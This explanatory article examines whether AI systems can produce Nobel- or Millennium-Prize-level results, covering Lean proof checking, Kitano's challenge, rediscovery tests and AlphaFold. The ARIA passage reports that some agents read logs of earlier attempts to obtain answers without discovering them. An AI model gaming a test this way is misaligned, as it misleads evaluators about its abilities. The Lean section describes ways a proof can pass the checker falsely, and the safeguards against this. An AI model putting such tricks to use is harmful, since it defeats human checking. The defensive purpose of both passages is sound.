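# Can AI systems produce Nobel-level research or prove famous conjectures, and what would that show about their abilities?

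## What counts as a prize-level result, and how one is checked

A prize-level result is research good enough to win a Nobel Prize or a comparable award, or research that settles a famous open problem, whether or not it wins a prize. People have proposed such a result as a test of machine intelligence for decades, but the test was hypothetical until recently. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had developed with the company's Claude model. AI systems have also contributed to discoveries in the experimental sciences, though the evidence there is more limited and more disputed. What these results show about AI systems' abilities depends partly on what the prizes reward and on how people can tell whether a result is right.

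### The Nobel Prizes, and mathematics without one

The Swedish industrialist Alfred Nobel left money in his will for annual prizes in physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature and peace. Sweden's central bank later added a prize in economic sciences. The science prizes reward particular achievements rather than general brilliance. For example, the will, reproduced in New World Encyclopedia's *Nobel Prize*, reserves the medical prize for "the most important discovery within the domain of physiology or medicine". Under the will, the Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the winners in physics and chemistry, and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm chooses the winners in medicine.

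Nobel wanted the prizes to reward work from the preceding year. In practice, the Nobel Foundation's statutes direct awards to the most recent achievements and allow older work if its significance has only recently become apparent. This is one reason awards often come decades after the work. In 1964 François Englert and Robert Brout, and separately Peter Higgs, published a theory of how elementary particles acquire mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particle in 2012, and the prize followed in 2013. The statutes also forbid splitting a prize among more than three people and exclude the work of people who have died. Brout had died in 2011, so Englert and Higgs shared the award. These rules don't clearly provide for a program as a winner, so a science prize for a discovery that an AI system made would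 go to at most three of the people behind it.

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but many regard the Fields Medal as its equivalent, as El Español's *Estos son los siete problemas de matemáticas que valen un millón* (2018) notes. The International Mathematical Union awards the medal every four years to mathematicians under forty. The Abel Prize, which the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters has given annually since 2003, has no age limit and tends to recognise a whole career. Both prizes usually honour a body of work, so neither is very well suited to judging a machine that has solved one hard problem. For example, the citation for Hong Wang, one of four medallists named in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *2026 Fields Medals* (2026), covers half a dozen topics in harmonic analysis and geometry.

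### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation in the United States, attached its money to single problems. In Paris on 24 May 2000, a century after David Hilbert presented his own famous list of problems in the same city, it offered 1 million dollars for each of seven:

- The Riemann hypothesis: do all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, have real part 1/2?
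- P versus NP: if a proposed solution to a problem is easy to check, is a solution also easy to find?
- Navier–Stokes: do the equations for the flow of water and air always have well-behaved solutions?
- Yang–Mills and the mass gap: can anyone give a rigorous foundation to the quantum theory behind particle physics, and prove that its lightest particle has a mass above zero?
- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture: does counting the points on certain cubic curves in modular arithmetic reveal how plentiful their rational points are?
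- The Hodge conjecture: how much of the shape of the solution set of some algebraic equations can further algebraic equations capture?
- The Poincaré conjecture: is a finite three-dimensional space without edges, in which every loop shrinks to a point, always a sphere in the topologist's sense?

*The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics*, a 2006 essay by the institute's founding president, Arthur Jaffe, describes how a small scientific board chose the problems. Each member listed old, important questions that had defeated serious attempts. Jaffe recalls that every list included the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture. The board added P versus NP after outside experts said that computer scientists considered it the leading open question in their field and logicians considered it the leading one in theirs. When a problem had a grander version, the board generally preferred the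 simplest. Jaffe acknowledges that taste played a part and that another board would have produced a different list. The size of the prize was also partly due to circumstance, because a publisher had just offered $1 million for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture and Jaffe worried that the comparison would overshadow the institute's plan. A place on the list is therefore good evidence that a problem is hard and central, but it doesn't measure how much harder that problem is than others.

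The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022, text dated September 2018) requires a solution to be published in a "qualifying outlet", normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, rather than submitted to the institute. At least two years must then pass, during which the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute judges this acceptance from evidence such as independent articles, conferences and awards. It may convene a committee to examine the work only after these conditions are met. The committee must have at least three members, including at least two experts in the area. The institute can still decline to award anything, and it doesn't have to explain why.

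Jaffe presents publication and the wait as safeguards: expert colleagues review the work, and the community has time to accept it, before the institute seeks opinions. Even eminent mathematicians' claims need such checks. In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, among the most distinguished mathematicians then alive, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that his colleagues never accepted. But the institute can apply these safeguards flexibly. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal, yet the institute named him the winner in March 2010. He turned the money down. The current rules let the institute relax its conditions on outlets if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

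The rules mention neither AI nor checking by computer. "Any person" without a disqualifying tie to the institute is eligible. The rules also call for special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, whose author may then share in the award. It is unsettled how these rules apply to a proof that a person developed with a machine. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do about the Riemann proof, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (December 2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that any award will have to wait for formal verification, but the written rules contain no such condition. A computer check might well speed up general acceptance, but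 it does not replace publication in a journal or shorten the two-year wait.

### Checking a proof and checking a fact

A proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from axioms or from earlier steps. Someone who checks every step knows that the theorem holds in all cases, but one bad step breaks the argument. Other kinds of evidence can't replace a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* notes that experiments and simulations suggest a mass gap, but the problem remains open because nobody has proved it.

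Empirical claims are different because their faults may lie outside the argument. In 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team eventually traced the error to its timing equipment, including a loose fibre-optic cable, which nobody could have found by checking the paper's reasoning. A neighbouring experiment also measured the neutrinos and found that they travelled no faster than light. These checks took several months. Checking a claim about a drug takes longer, because other laboratories have to repeat the work and patients have to take the drug. An AI system that proposes hypotheses faster does not shorten this process, which depends on how quickly cells grow and patients recover.

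Proofs can be hard to check. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, referees found a serious gap, which took him about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. Most results never get that much scrutiny. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) uses the term "trust bottleneck" for the fact that no mathematician can personally verify everything they rely on. A machine that produces hundreds of proofs makes this bottleneck much worse, unless another machine can check them.

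### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Software then checks every logical step. Mathematicians call a proof in this form a formal proof. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* has a very small one. It shows that if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p":

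```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The top line names the theorem and states it for any two propositions p and q. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The word `by` opens the proof. The next step, `intro h`, assumes that "p and q" holds and names this assumption h. The remaining goal is "q and p", which `apply And.intro` splits into proving q and then proving p. The last two lines prove q from the right half of h and p from the left half. Swapping them causes Lean to report an error, because a proof of p does not prove q.

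Instructions such as `intro` and `apply` are called tactics. Lean uses them to build a proof term, which for this theorem is a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the opposite order. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, then checks that the term proves the statement. The kernel applies the same rules whether the term came from a mathematician, a search program or a language model. In *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that Lean suits AI because it separates the trusted kernel from untrusted proof terms. A model can make any number of bad guesses as long as the final term passes the kernel's check.

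Most Lean proofs build on a shared library called Mathlib, so people don't have to start from basic logic each time. Mathlib contains over a million lines of definitions and theorems from algebra, analysis, topology and other fields, as well as statements of some famous conjectures.

Formal proofs of serious theorems used to take people years, but AI has quickly changed that. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of agents (AI models that plan and use tools in a loop) had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. The agents largely followed Wiles's argument, so their achievement was translating a known proof, not discovering new mathematics. Their work also showed that Lean can handle a proof of that depth.

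### Four questions for a Lean proof

Saying that a proof "has been checked in Lean" can mean several things. On 12 November 2026, the Xena Project, a blog started by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, published "And the proof is checked in Lean", a post with four criteria for judging such a claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies them to Alpöge's proof and finds that it meets all four. The criteria, phrased as questions, are as follows.

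People have to check that a formal statement matches the theorem it is named after, because Lean doesn't. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns how easily someone can write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it, although it is not the Riemann hypothesis. The error may be in a definition far from the statement itself. In *Lean*, slides for a talk, de Moura (2026) proves that the square of an odd number is odd, where "odd" means of the form 2k + 1, using (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. If he had carelessly defined "odd" as 2k, Lean would have accepted a proof of a theorem with the same name, but about even numbers. If the statement is in Mathlib, the library's maintainers have already compared it with the mathematics.

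One check is whether the code compiles. Lean and Mathlib change often, so a file that works on its author's computer may fail on other people's. The Lean community therefore asks for a complete project that fixes the version of every component, so that others can build it and get the same result. The build must also include the file with the main theorem, or Lean won't check the proof.

A proof that Lean accepts may not prove the intended statement, because Lean lets users redefine basic notation, even the natural numbers. A theorem can therefore look like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something else. A tool named `comparator` tests whether the submitted theorem matches the intended statement, which someone writes in a separate, trusted file. The Lean reference manual recommends this for high-risk cases, including proof competitions with large rewards and proofs from "unaligned AI". The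 manual also explains that the protection depends on a correct statement in the trusted file and on the sandbox that confines the submitted code while it builds.

A proof that Lean accepts can still be invalid. The author may have used the word `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a step temporarily without proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* uses `sorry` alone to "prove" that 2 = 2. An author can also add a false axiom and derive anything from it. The command `#print axioms` exposes both problems by listing the axioms a proof depends on, which should include none beyond Lean's three standard ones. A bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, could also let an invalid proof through. Programmers have written independent kernels in other languages, and a proof that passes several of them is unlikely to depend on a bug in one.

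A proof that meets all four criteria is about as certain as mathematics gets, but it may still be one that nobody understands. The Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that convincing people of a theorem and explaining it used to be the same act, since only a person who followed the reasoning could check it. Lean can check a proof that no person has followed. The Clay institute, explaining why proofs matter, said that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

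### Necessary, sufficient, or merely evidence

Suppose an AI system produces a prize-level result that passes every check. People often confuse three claims about what this would imply for general intelligence, which here means roughly the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

One claim is that a system must be able to produce prize-level results to count as generally intelligent. This is hard to believe if ordinary people are the model for general intelligence, because almost no one has ever proved a famous conjecture. It is more plausible if "general intelligence" means matching the best experts in every field. Under either definition, a sceptic could use the claim to argue that a machine that fails is not generally intelligent, but a machine's success would not settle whether it is.

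Calling such results *sufficient* means claiming that any system that produces one must be generally intelligent. A single counterexample would refute this, and a fair candidate is EQP, a theorem-proving program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory. In 1996 it proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been an open question in algebra since the 1930s, yet it could only search for proofs of a certain sort. The Robbins conjecture was never as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, but a defender of sufficiency who raises this objection has to explain why fame, or difficulty for humans, should make the difference.

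The weaker claim is that a prize-level result is *evidence*, which means that it is likelier to come from a generally intelligent system than from one that is not. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the system is generally intelligent ÷ chance of the result if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks an AI system has a 20% chance of being generally intelligent, or odds of 1 to 4. If a generally intelligent system would be four times as likely as a narrower one to produce the result, seeing the result raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If it would be only 1.2 times as likely, the odds rise to 0.3 to 1, or about 23%. Two people can therefore agree that a proof is correct, and agree on how impressive it is, but disagree about how likely a narrower system was to find it. In that case, one may change her mind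 while the other barely does.

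## Proposals to make a great discovery the test of AI

A great discovery is a good test of AI only if systems without the ability being tested would rarely make one. Three well-known proposals are a challenge from the Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, a definition from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a thought experiment from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In each case, a system could pass without the ability the proposer had in mind.

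### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, called for an AI system that makes major biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. In the 1990s he had already helped found RoboCup, whose goal is a team of humanoid robots that can beat the football World Cup winners by 2050. The discovery challenge had no target date at first. He proposed it in response to human limits. Researchers publish over a million papers a year, more than anyone can read, and the papers leave out details that readers fill in for themselves. One of his examples is a sentence that reports that a protein carries a certain complex out of the cell nucleus, but doesn't specify where the complex goes or whether every form of it is carried out.

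Kitano's remedy was to treat discovery as a search. A computer would generate as many hypotheses as it could, test them, add those that passed to its store of knowledge and repeat the process. He drew confidence from chess, where brute force succeeded after early AI researchers had expected it to fail. At this stage he had no interest in imitating people. He contrasted his challenge with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and wrote that a machine need not make discoveries the way a human scientist does.

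The idea that the AI should pass for a human scientist came later. AIwire (2020) quoted Kitano as wanting the Nobel Committee to honour an AI system "without noticing it is an AI system". Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, gave the proposal its name and its best-known form, which is to develop "AI Scientists" that do research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. His first goal is for the system to make discoveries at scale and with a high degree of autonomy. His second is for it to choose its own research topics and explain, in publications and elsewhere, how it reached its findings and why they matter.

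Kitano leaves open whether a machine that met both goals would resemble a top human scientist or work in a recognisably different way. If experts could not tell it from a person, it would pass the Feigenbaum test, a variant of the Turing test that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed in 2003. In this test, an expert questions a leading specialist and a machine about their field and tries to work out which is which. Kitano sets a looser criterion for the challenge itself, which he would consider practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to guard against confusion about a candidate's true identity. He thinks this could happen because people took Bitcoin seriously although nobody had met its inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. A developer could likewise give an AI Scientist a name, a researcher's ID number and a list of publications.

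Requiring an AI to win a Nobel Prize by 2050 makes the Nobel committees the judges, and they are not well placed to judge this. They assess discoveries, often decades after the work, so a prize by 2050 probably requires a discovery well before then. Laureates also disagree about whether a machine could win. At a Nobel event in Seoul in September 2026, the physicist Brian Schmidt said it could not, while the biologist Craig Mello asked why not, since the prize honours discoveries, according to a Korean newspaper report (유, 2026, *AI 발전하더라도 인간 역할은 변함 없어*).

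A worse problem is that the disguise would also hide the people helping the machine. Good biologists could choose the problem, throw out the bad hypotheses and write the paper under the invented name, and the committee couldn't tell how little the AI had contributed. Descriptions of the challenge don't even agree on how much help is allowed. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), a notice for a talk by an official of the US Office of Naval Research Global, allows for AI scientists that collaborate as well as ones that work alone. Scientific American describes a system that makes its breakthrough "without human intervention". Alpöge's work with Claude could perhaps serve as a model for the version that allows collaboration, but it would fail the other.

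A system that tests enough hypotheses might also find something important by luck. That would matter little to Kitano, who wants an engine of discovery whether or not it works as people do. He guards against a single lucky hit by asking for a continuous flow of discoveries, and he calls the prize a symbol. But a machine that succeeds in one field by testing a huge number of hypotheses is weak evidence of general intelligence.

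The research programme behind the challenge has to deal with the ways science is harder than a board game. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, but a program can describe each one exactly and score a finished game with very little computation. The number of possible hypotheses has no such limit, published data contain errors, and experiments are slow and expensive. Kitano therefore proposes to start with hypotheses that a given molecular mechanism underlies a given biological process. These hypotheses form a tree, and the system would verify the ones at the bottom before testing those that depend on them. Where papers contradict each other, it would keep several internally consistent versions of the literature and adjust their probabilities as new data came in. Robots would do the lab work. Kitano cites an analysis of 1,628 papers which found that commercial robots could already carry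 out 86–89% of the experimental protocols.

Kitano's models for this are Adam and Eve, two "robot scientists" from the laboratory of Ross King, who helps to organise the challenge. Adam studied yeast genes and Eve screened drugs for neglected diseases. Kitano describes both as highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the procedure in detail. King counted about 100 robot scientists by October 2024, according to the Khaleej Times. The challenge has also led to a series of workshops. At one near Stockholm in October 2023, the participants decided to write a declaration on the ethical use of AI in science. *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, by King, Kitano and colleagues, gives the aim as "Nobel-quality" discoveries by 2050. This aim is easier to defend because it doesn't require an AI to win a prize or pass as human, although someone still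 has to decide which discoveries are of Nobel quality.

### Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner

Amodei's standard compares AI with Nobel Prize winners and does not require it to win a prize. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described "powerful AI" as a model that is, in terms of pure intelligence, "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. The passage, which Leonhard (2024) reposted in *Defining artificial general intelligence*, adds that such a model can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. According to the summary in the Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, the system must also act autonomously over long periods, use digital tools, coordinate many copies of itself and work much faster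 than people.

Amodei wrote this definition to make clear what kind of AI his optimistic essay was about, not as a test. In March 2025 Anthropic used a close variant in advice to the White House, saying it expected systems that match or exceed Nobel winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* to mark the level at which AI raises concerns for civilisation as a whole.

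The 2026 essay extends the comparison to an imagined country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) paraphrased this as a country with the knowledge of 50 million laureates, which is a much weaker claim, because a model can have all the knowledge that laureates have without being able to do what they did.

No person has ever met Amodei's standard as literally stated. Laureates are specialists, and a great chemist is usually an ordinary programmer and may be a poor novelist. But some of his examples are much easier than the standard itself. EQP, a theorem prover from 1996, met the one about proving unsolved theorems, though it could do nothing else. A developer could therefore collect separate successes, such as a proof from one system and a large program from another, and claim to have met the standard in most fields. To support that claim,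 the developer would need to test a single system on new problems in every field and count its failures.

Amodei doesn't say who should check whether a system meets his description. In practice, whoever uses the phrase decides, and the companies that build the systems have an interest in the answer. Lean can check a proof, but there is no equivalent for novels, and "most relevant fields" lets people leave out fields where a system does badly. The Public Knowledge Project complains that the list omits robust generalisation, abstraction and models of how the world works. Amodei could answer that a system would need these, whatever exactly they are, to outdo laureates in most fields. That seems right, but it only helps if someone has measured the system's performance across those fields, and a few celebrated results don't provide that measurement.

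### Rediscovering general relativity

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026), Hassabis proposes training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could independently arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that did so to have artificial general intelligence (AGI).

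Kitano explicitly wanted new discoveries, not rediscoveries, but a rediscovery is much easier to judge. Physicists already know general relativity, for example, so they wouldn't have to wait decades for its importance to emerge, and they could check a system's numerical predictions. In 1911 Einstein calculated how far the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight and got about half the right value. His 1915 theory gives about 1.75 arcseconds. It also accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers had been unable to explain since 1859. Producing Einstein's equations and both numbers would be a far more specific achievement than suggesting that space might be curved, which mathematicians had already speculated about in the nineteenth century.

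A system with a 1911 cutoff would start from Einstein's own half-finished work. By then he had published special relativity and the principle that started him towards the general theory, that someone falling freely in a closed box can't detect gravity. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry, and the mathematics of curved spaces was in print. The system would still have to see that these pieces belonged together and find the equations. Earlier cutoffs call for the same caution. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how an experiment in 1887 failed to find the expected effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium for light. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten and so hide the effect. Much of what special relativity needed was therefore available before 1905, inside a theory that still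 had an ether. Einstein did without the ether, and a judge who looked only for familiar formulas could miss whether a machine had done the same.

A system could also pass with unintended help from the testers. The instruction "find a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity" gives the system a question that Einstein had to recognise for himself as worth years of work. Testers who ran the system 10,000 times and picked the answer closest to general relativity would be using their own knowledge of the theory to make the discovery. In a fair test, they would fix the wording and the number of attempts in advance, and would count every wrong theory that the system proposed with as much confidence as the right one.

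Einstein could look up measurements or wait for new ones, which a model with a fixed body of text cannot do. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test of whether AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs, in which the system may ask for experiments. People supply results only for experiments that were possible at the time of the original discovery. This is closer to how science works, but each reply could hint at the answer.

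### Models that have read only old text

Hassabis's test needs a model with no information about events after its cutoff, and telling a modern model to forget them doesn't produce one. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes attempts to make leading models write as if it were 1914. Depending on the model, as many as 20% of the outputs contained disclaimers that something "is not yet known" in 1914, which shows that the model still had the later information. The paper's alternative was GPT-1914, a small model of the type OpenAI released in 2019, trained from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914. The training might have cost $1,440 at commercial computing rates. The paper concludes that training from scratch is the only sure way to avoid anachronism, but leaves open whether such models can ever reason as well as those trained on the modern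 web.

Larger models followed in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from texts up to 1913. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions with examples in modern language, so Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in their examples to vocabulary from the historical documents. They also wrote a benchmark of 2,344 historical events to test the model's knowledge of history and check that it doesn't extend past the cutoff. They report reasonable performance on tests of language understanding, which are far less demanding than theoretical physics.

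Talkie is bigger still, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Talkie's developers scanned the texts with conventional character recognition because modern AI models that read page images can insert present-day facts into an old text. Talkie can hold a conversation, but it can't be used to test Hassabis's own example, general relativity, which was already fifteen years old by 1930. It could in principle be tested on later discoveries, such as the neutron in 1932 or nuclear fission in 1938.

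*SciTBERT* (2026) takes the idea furthest for recent science. Its developers train a separate model for each cutoff year, using only papers, patents and web text that existed by then. They also build a new tokenizer for each year. A tokenizer splits text into fragments called tokens, and one built on later text could contain a token for a word coined after the cutoff. But SciTBERT is a tool for analysing scientific text. It is trained to fill in hidden words in passages of at most 512 tokens, and it couldn't write out a theory.

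These projects show that people can build models with a real cutoff, and also why a failure on Hassabis's test would be hard to interpret. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly sixty times as many as Talkie's developers had. A model trained only on old text that failed to produce general relativity might lack the ability, or it might have had too little to learn from. Einstein needed far less reading, but language models learn much less efficiently from text than people do. A model that succeeded might have seen part of the answer in its training text. TypewriterLM's cutoff is two years later than the one Hassabis proposed, and in 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a first draft of the theory. A single misdated document could contain even more of it.

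Other researchers have tried to avoid the shortage of old text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses ordinary models but disguises landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, then asks the model to reconstruct the solution. The solution is still in the model's training data, so a model that recognises the puzzle can simply recall it. ARIA (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, places agents in invented worlds whose rules they have to work out by experiment. Models can't have read these rules anywhere, so the developers can use the strongest modern ones. Even so, in early runs some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts when they had access to them, which would have produced a correct answer without any discovery. On one of ARIA's two benchmarks, the headline scores also take each model's best of three runs per world, so they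 measure what a model can do at its best more than how reliably it does it.

### Wolf's objection

In all these rediscovery tests, a person chose what the machine should discover. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks this leaves out the most important part of science. His essay *The Einstein AI model*, published in early 2025, responded to Amodei's prediction that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf argued that current models are good at answering questions but don't ask ones that nobody has thought of or dared to ask. Without this ability, he expected "yes-men on servers" instead of the geniuses Amodei predicted. Talking to Fortune (2025), he contrasted mastering Go, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did, with inventing a game as good as Go. He said that models look for the most likely answer, while great discoveries are usually the most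 interesting one.

Several prominent scientists hold similar views. The physicist Duncan Haldane thinks language models basically repeat what people have already published, while the best discoveries are often accidents (Kumar 2026, *Nobel laureates in Dubai*). Hassabis himself says that solving a conjecture isn't enough and that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures (heise online, *Google DeepMind CEO*). Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, makes a more technical version of the objection in *LLMs can’t jump*. He thinks AI has mastered or soon will master finding patterns in data and deducing consequences from axioms, but he distinguishes both from inventing the hypothesis in the first place. His example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data to find patterns in.

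Kitano had answered a version of this objection nine years before Wolf raised it. When scientists kept asking him whether AI could have the intuition to ask the right question, he replied that the right question matters because time and money are short, and that a machine able to test enormous numbers of hypotheses could ask many wrong questions without running out of either. He also addressed accidental discoveries. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical and produced an unexpected film, which led to plastics that conduct electricity and to a Nobel Prize. Kitano treats the mistake as a random step outside the usual range. A robot can take such steps on purpose, for example by trying concentrations a thousand times higher than normal.

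The answer is only partly convincing. In his 2021 paper, Kitano concedes that an AI Scientist would still have limited resources, and says that how it should choose which hypotheses to sample is a major research problem. That problem is close to deciding which questions are worth asking. Shirakawa's discovery also depended on his noticing that the film from his laboratory accident was interesting, and a robot that repeated the mistake would need some way to notice that too.

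A better reply is that a lot of prize-winning science begins with an obvious question. Shinya Yamanaka, another of Kitano's examples, set out to turn ordinary cells back into stem cells, searched among candidate factors until he found four that worked, and shared the Nobel Prize in 2012. The Millennium Prize Problems are by definition questions that people had already asked. If Wolf is right, machines could still produce many prize-level results, but he would deny that these results amount to an Einstein. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to refute him, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question, although a long proof may require its author to pose many smaller questions.

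Wolf's remark about likely answers is easier to dispute. It applies to a model that only imitates text, but developers can also train a system on whether its attempts succeed. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's program, learned Go without any human games and outplayed the version that had studied them. Its training did not favor the moves people were likely to make. But Go has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, and nobody has an equally clear definition of an interesting question. Programs can produce new questions in bulk. The Ramanujan Machine, for example, generates conjectured formulas for constants such as π. It is harder to decide which ones deserve a year of a mathematician's time.

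Wolf wants benchmarks to measure whether a model challenges what it learned in training and asks non-obvious questions that open new lines of research. He suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know about and seeing whether it starts to ask the right questions. This resembles Hassabis's test, except that the model isn't told to find a theory of gravity, just as Einstein wasn't. The judges could recognise the question that led to the discovery because they would already know the discovery. But if the model asked a question that nobody had pursued, they couldn't quickly tell whether it was a bad one.

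## AlphaFold and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts what shape a given protein will take, a question biologists had been asking for half a century. In 2024 two of the people who built it shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold only predicts molecular structures, so the case bears on whether prize-level science requires general intelligence.

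### The prediction problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link a residue. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000, against billions of known sequences.

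Christian Anfinsen shared the 1972 chemistry prize for work showing that a protein's sequence can be enough to determine its shape. In principle, a computer could therefore calculate the shape from the sequence. One approach is to simulate the forces between atoms, but this takes too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. The other is to infer the shape from clues in the protein's evolutionary history. AlphaFold 2, which made the breakthrough in 2020, relies heavily on those clues and has some geometry built into its design.

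### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up so that corresponding residues share a column. Suppose residue 12 is usually positively charged and residue 80 negatively charged, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two residues probably touch in the folded protein, because reversing only one charge would have made them repel each other. The program can also use the structures of similar proteins if laboratories have already measured them.

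A neural network then updates two tables in each of its 48 successive blocks. One table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues, which encodes information about how the two are related in space. Patterns in the sequences change the entries for pairs, and those entries affect how the network compares the sequences.

Some of the updates take residues three at a time, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from residue B, and B is 6 ångströms from residue C, then A and C can't be more than 11 ångströms apart. The updates adjust each pair's entry using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to, which makes consistent distances easier for the network to learn but doesn't guarantee them.

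The structure module then turns this information into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point and facing the same way, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The pieces don't have to stay connected during this process, so the module can adjust every part of the protein at once without dragging the rest of the chain along. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. The whole network then runs again with its previous output as an extra input, for four passes in all. Finally, conventional physics software removes small errors such as overlapping atoms.

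Along with the structure, the network gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the distances around that residue would match an experimental structure. When Jumper and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores on 10,795 protein chains, a predicted 90 corresponded on average to an actual score of about 89, though individual chains varied. A biologist can therefore see which parts of a prediction to distrust. Accuracy drops substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. The 2021 system was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

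AlphaFold's developers trained the network on protein structures that laboratories had released by April 2018 through the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They also used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the archive's structures.

### The blind test of 2020

The field already had a way to test such claims through CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), an organisation that has run a competition every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect structures that laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but haven't made public. They send out only the sequences, and research groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains that the assessors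 don't know which group made which prediction. Using unpublished structures avoids the main weakness of asking a model to rediscover general relativity, which is that the answers may have leaked into the training data.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, measures how closely a predicted backbone matches the experimental one. The assessors lay one over the other and calculate the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the score as the average of the four percentages. If the percentages were 70, 90, 98 and 100, for example, the score would be 89.5. A score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Because experiments also have errors, the organisers treat anything above about 90 as competitive with a laboratory measurement.

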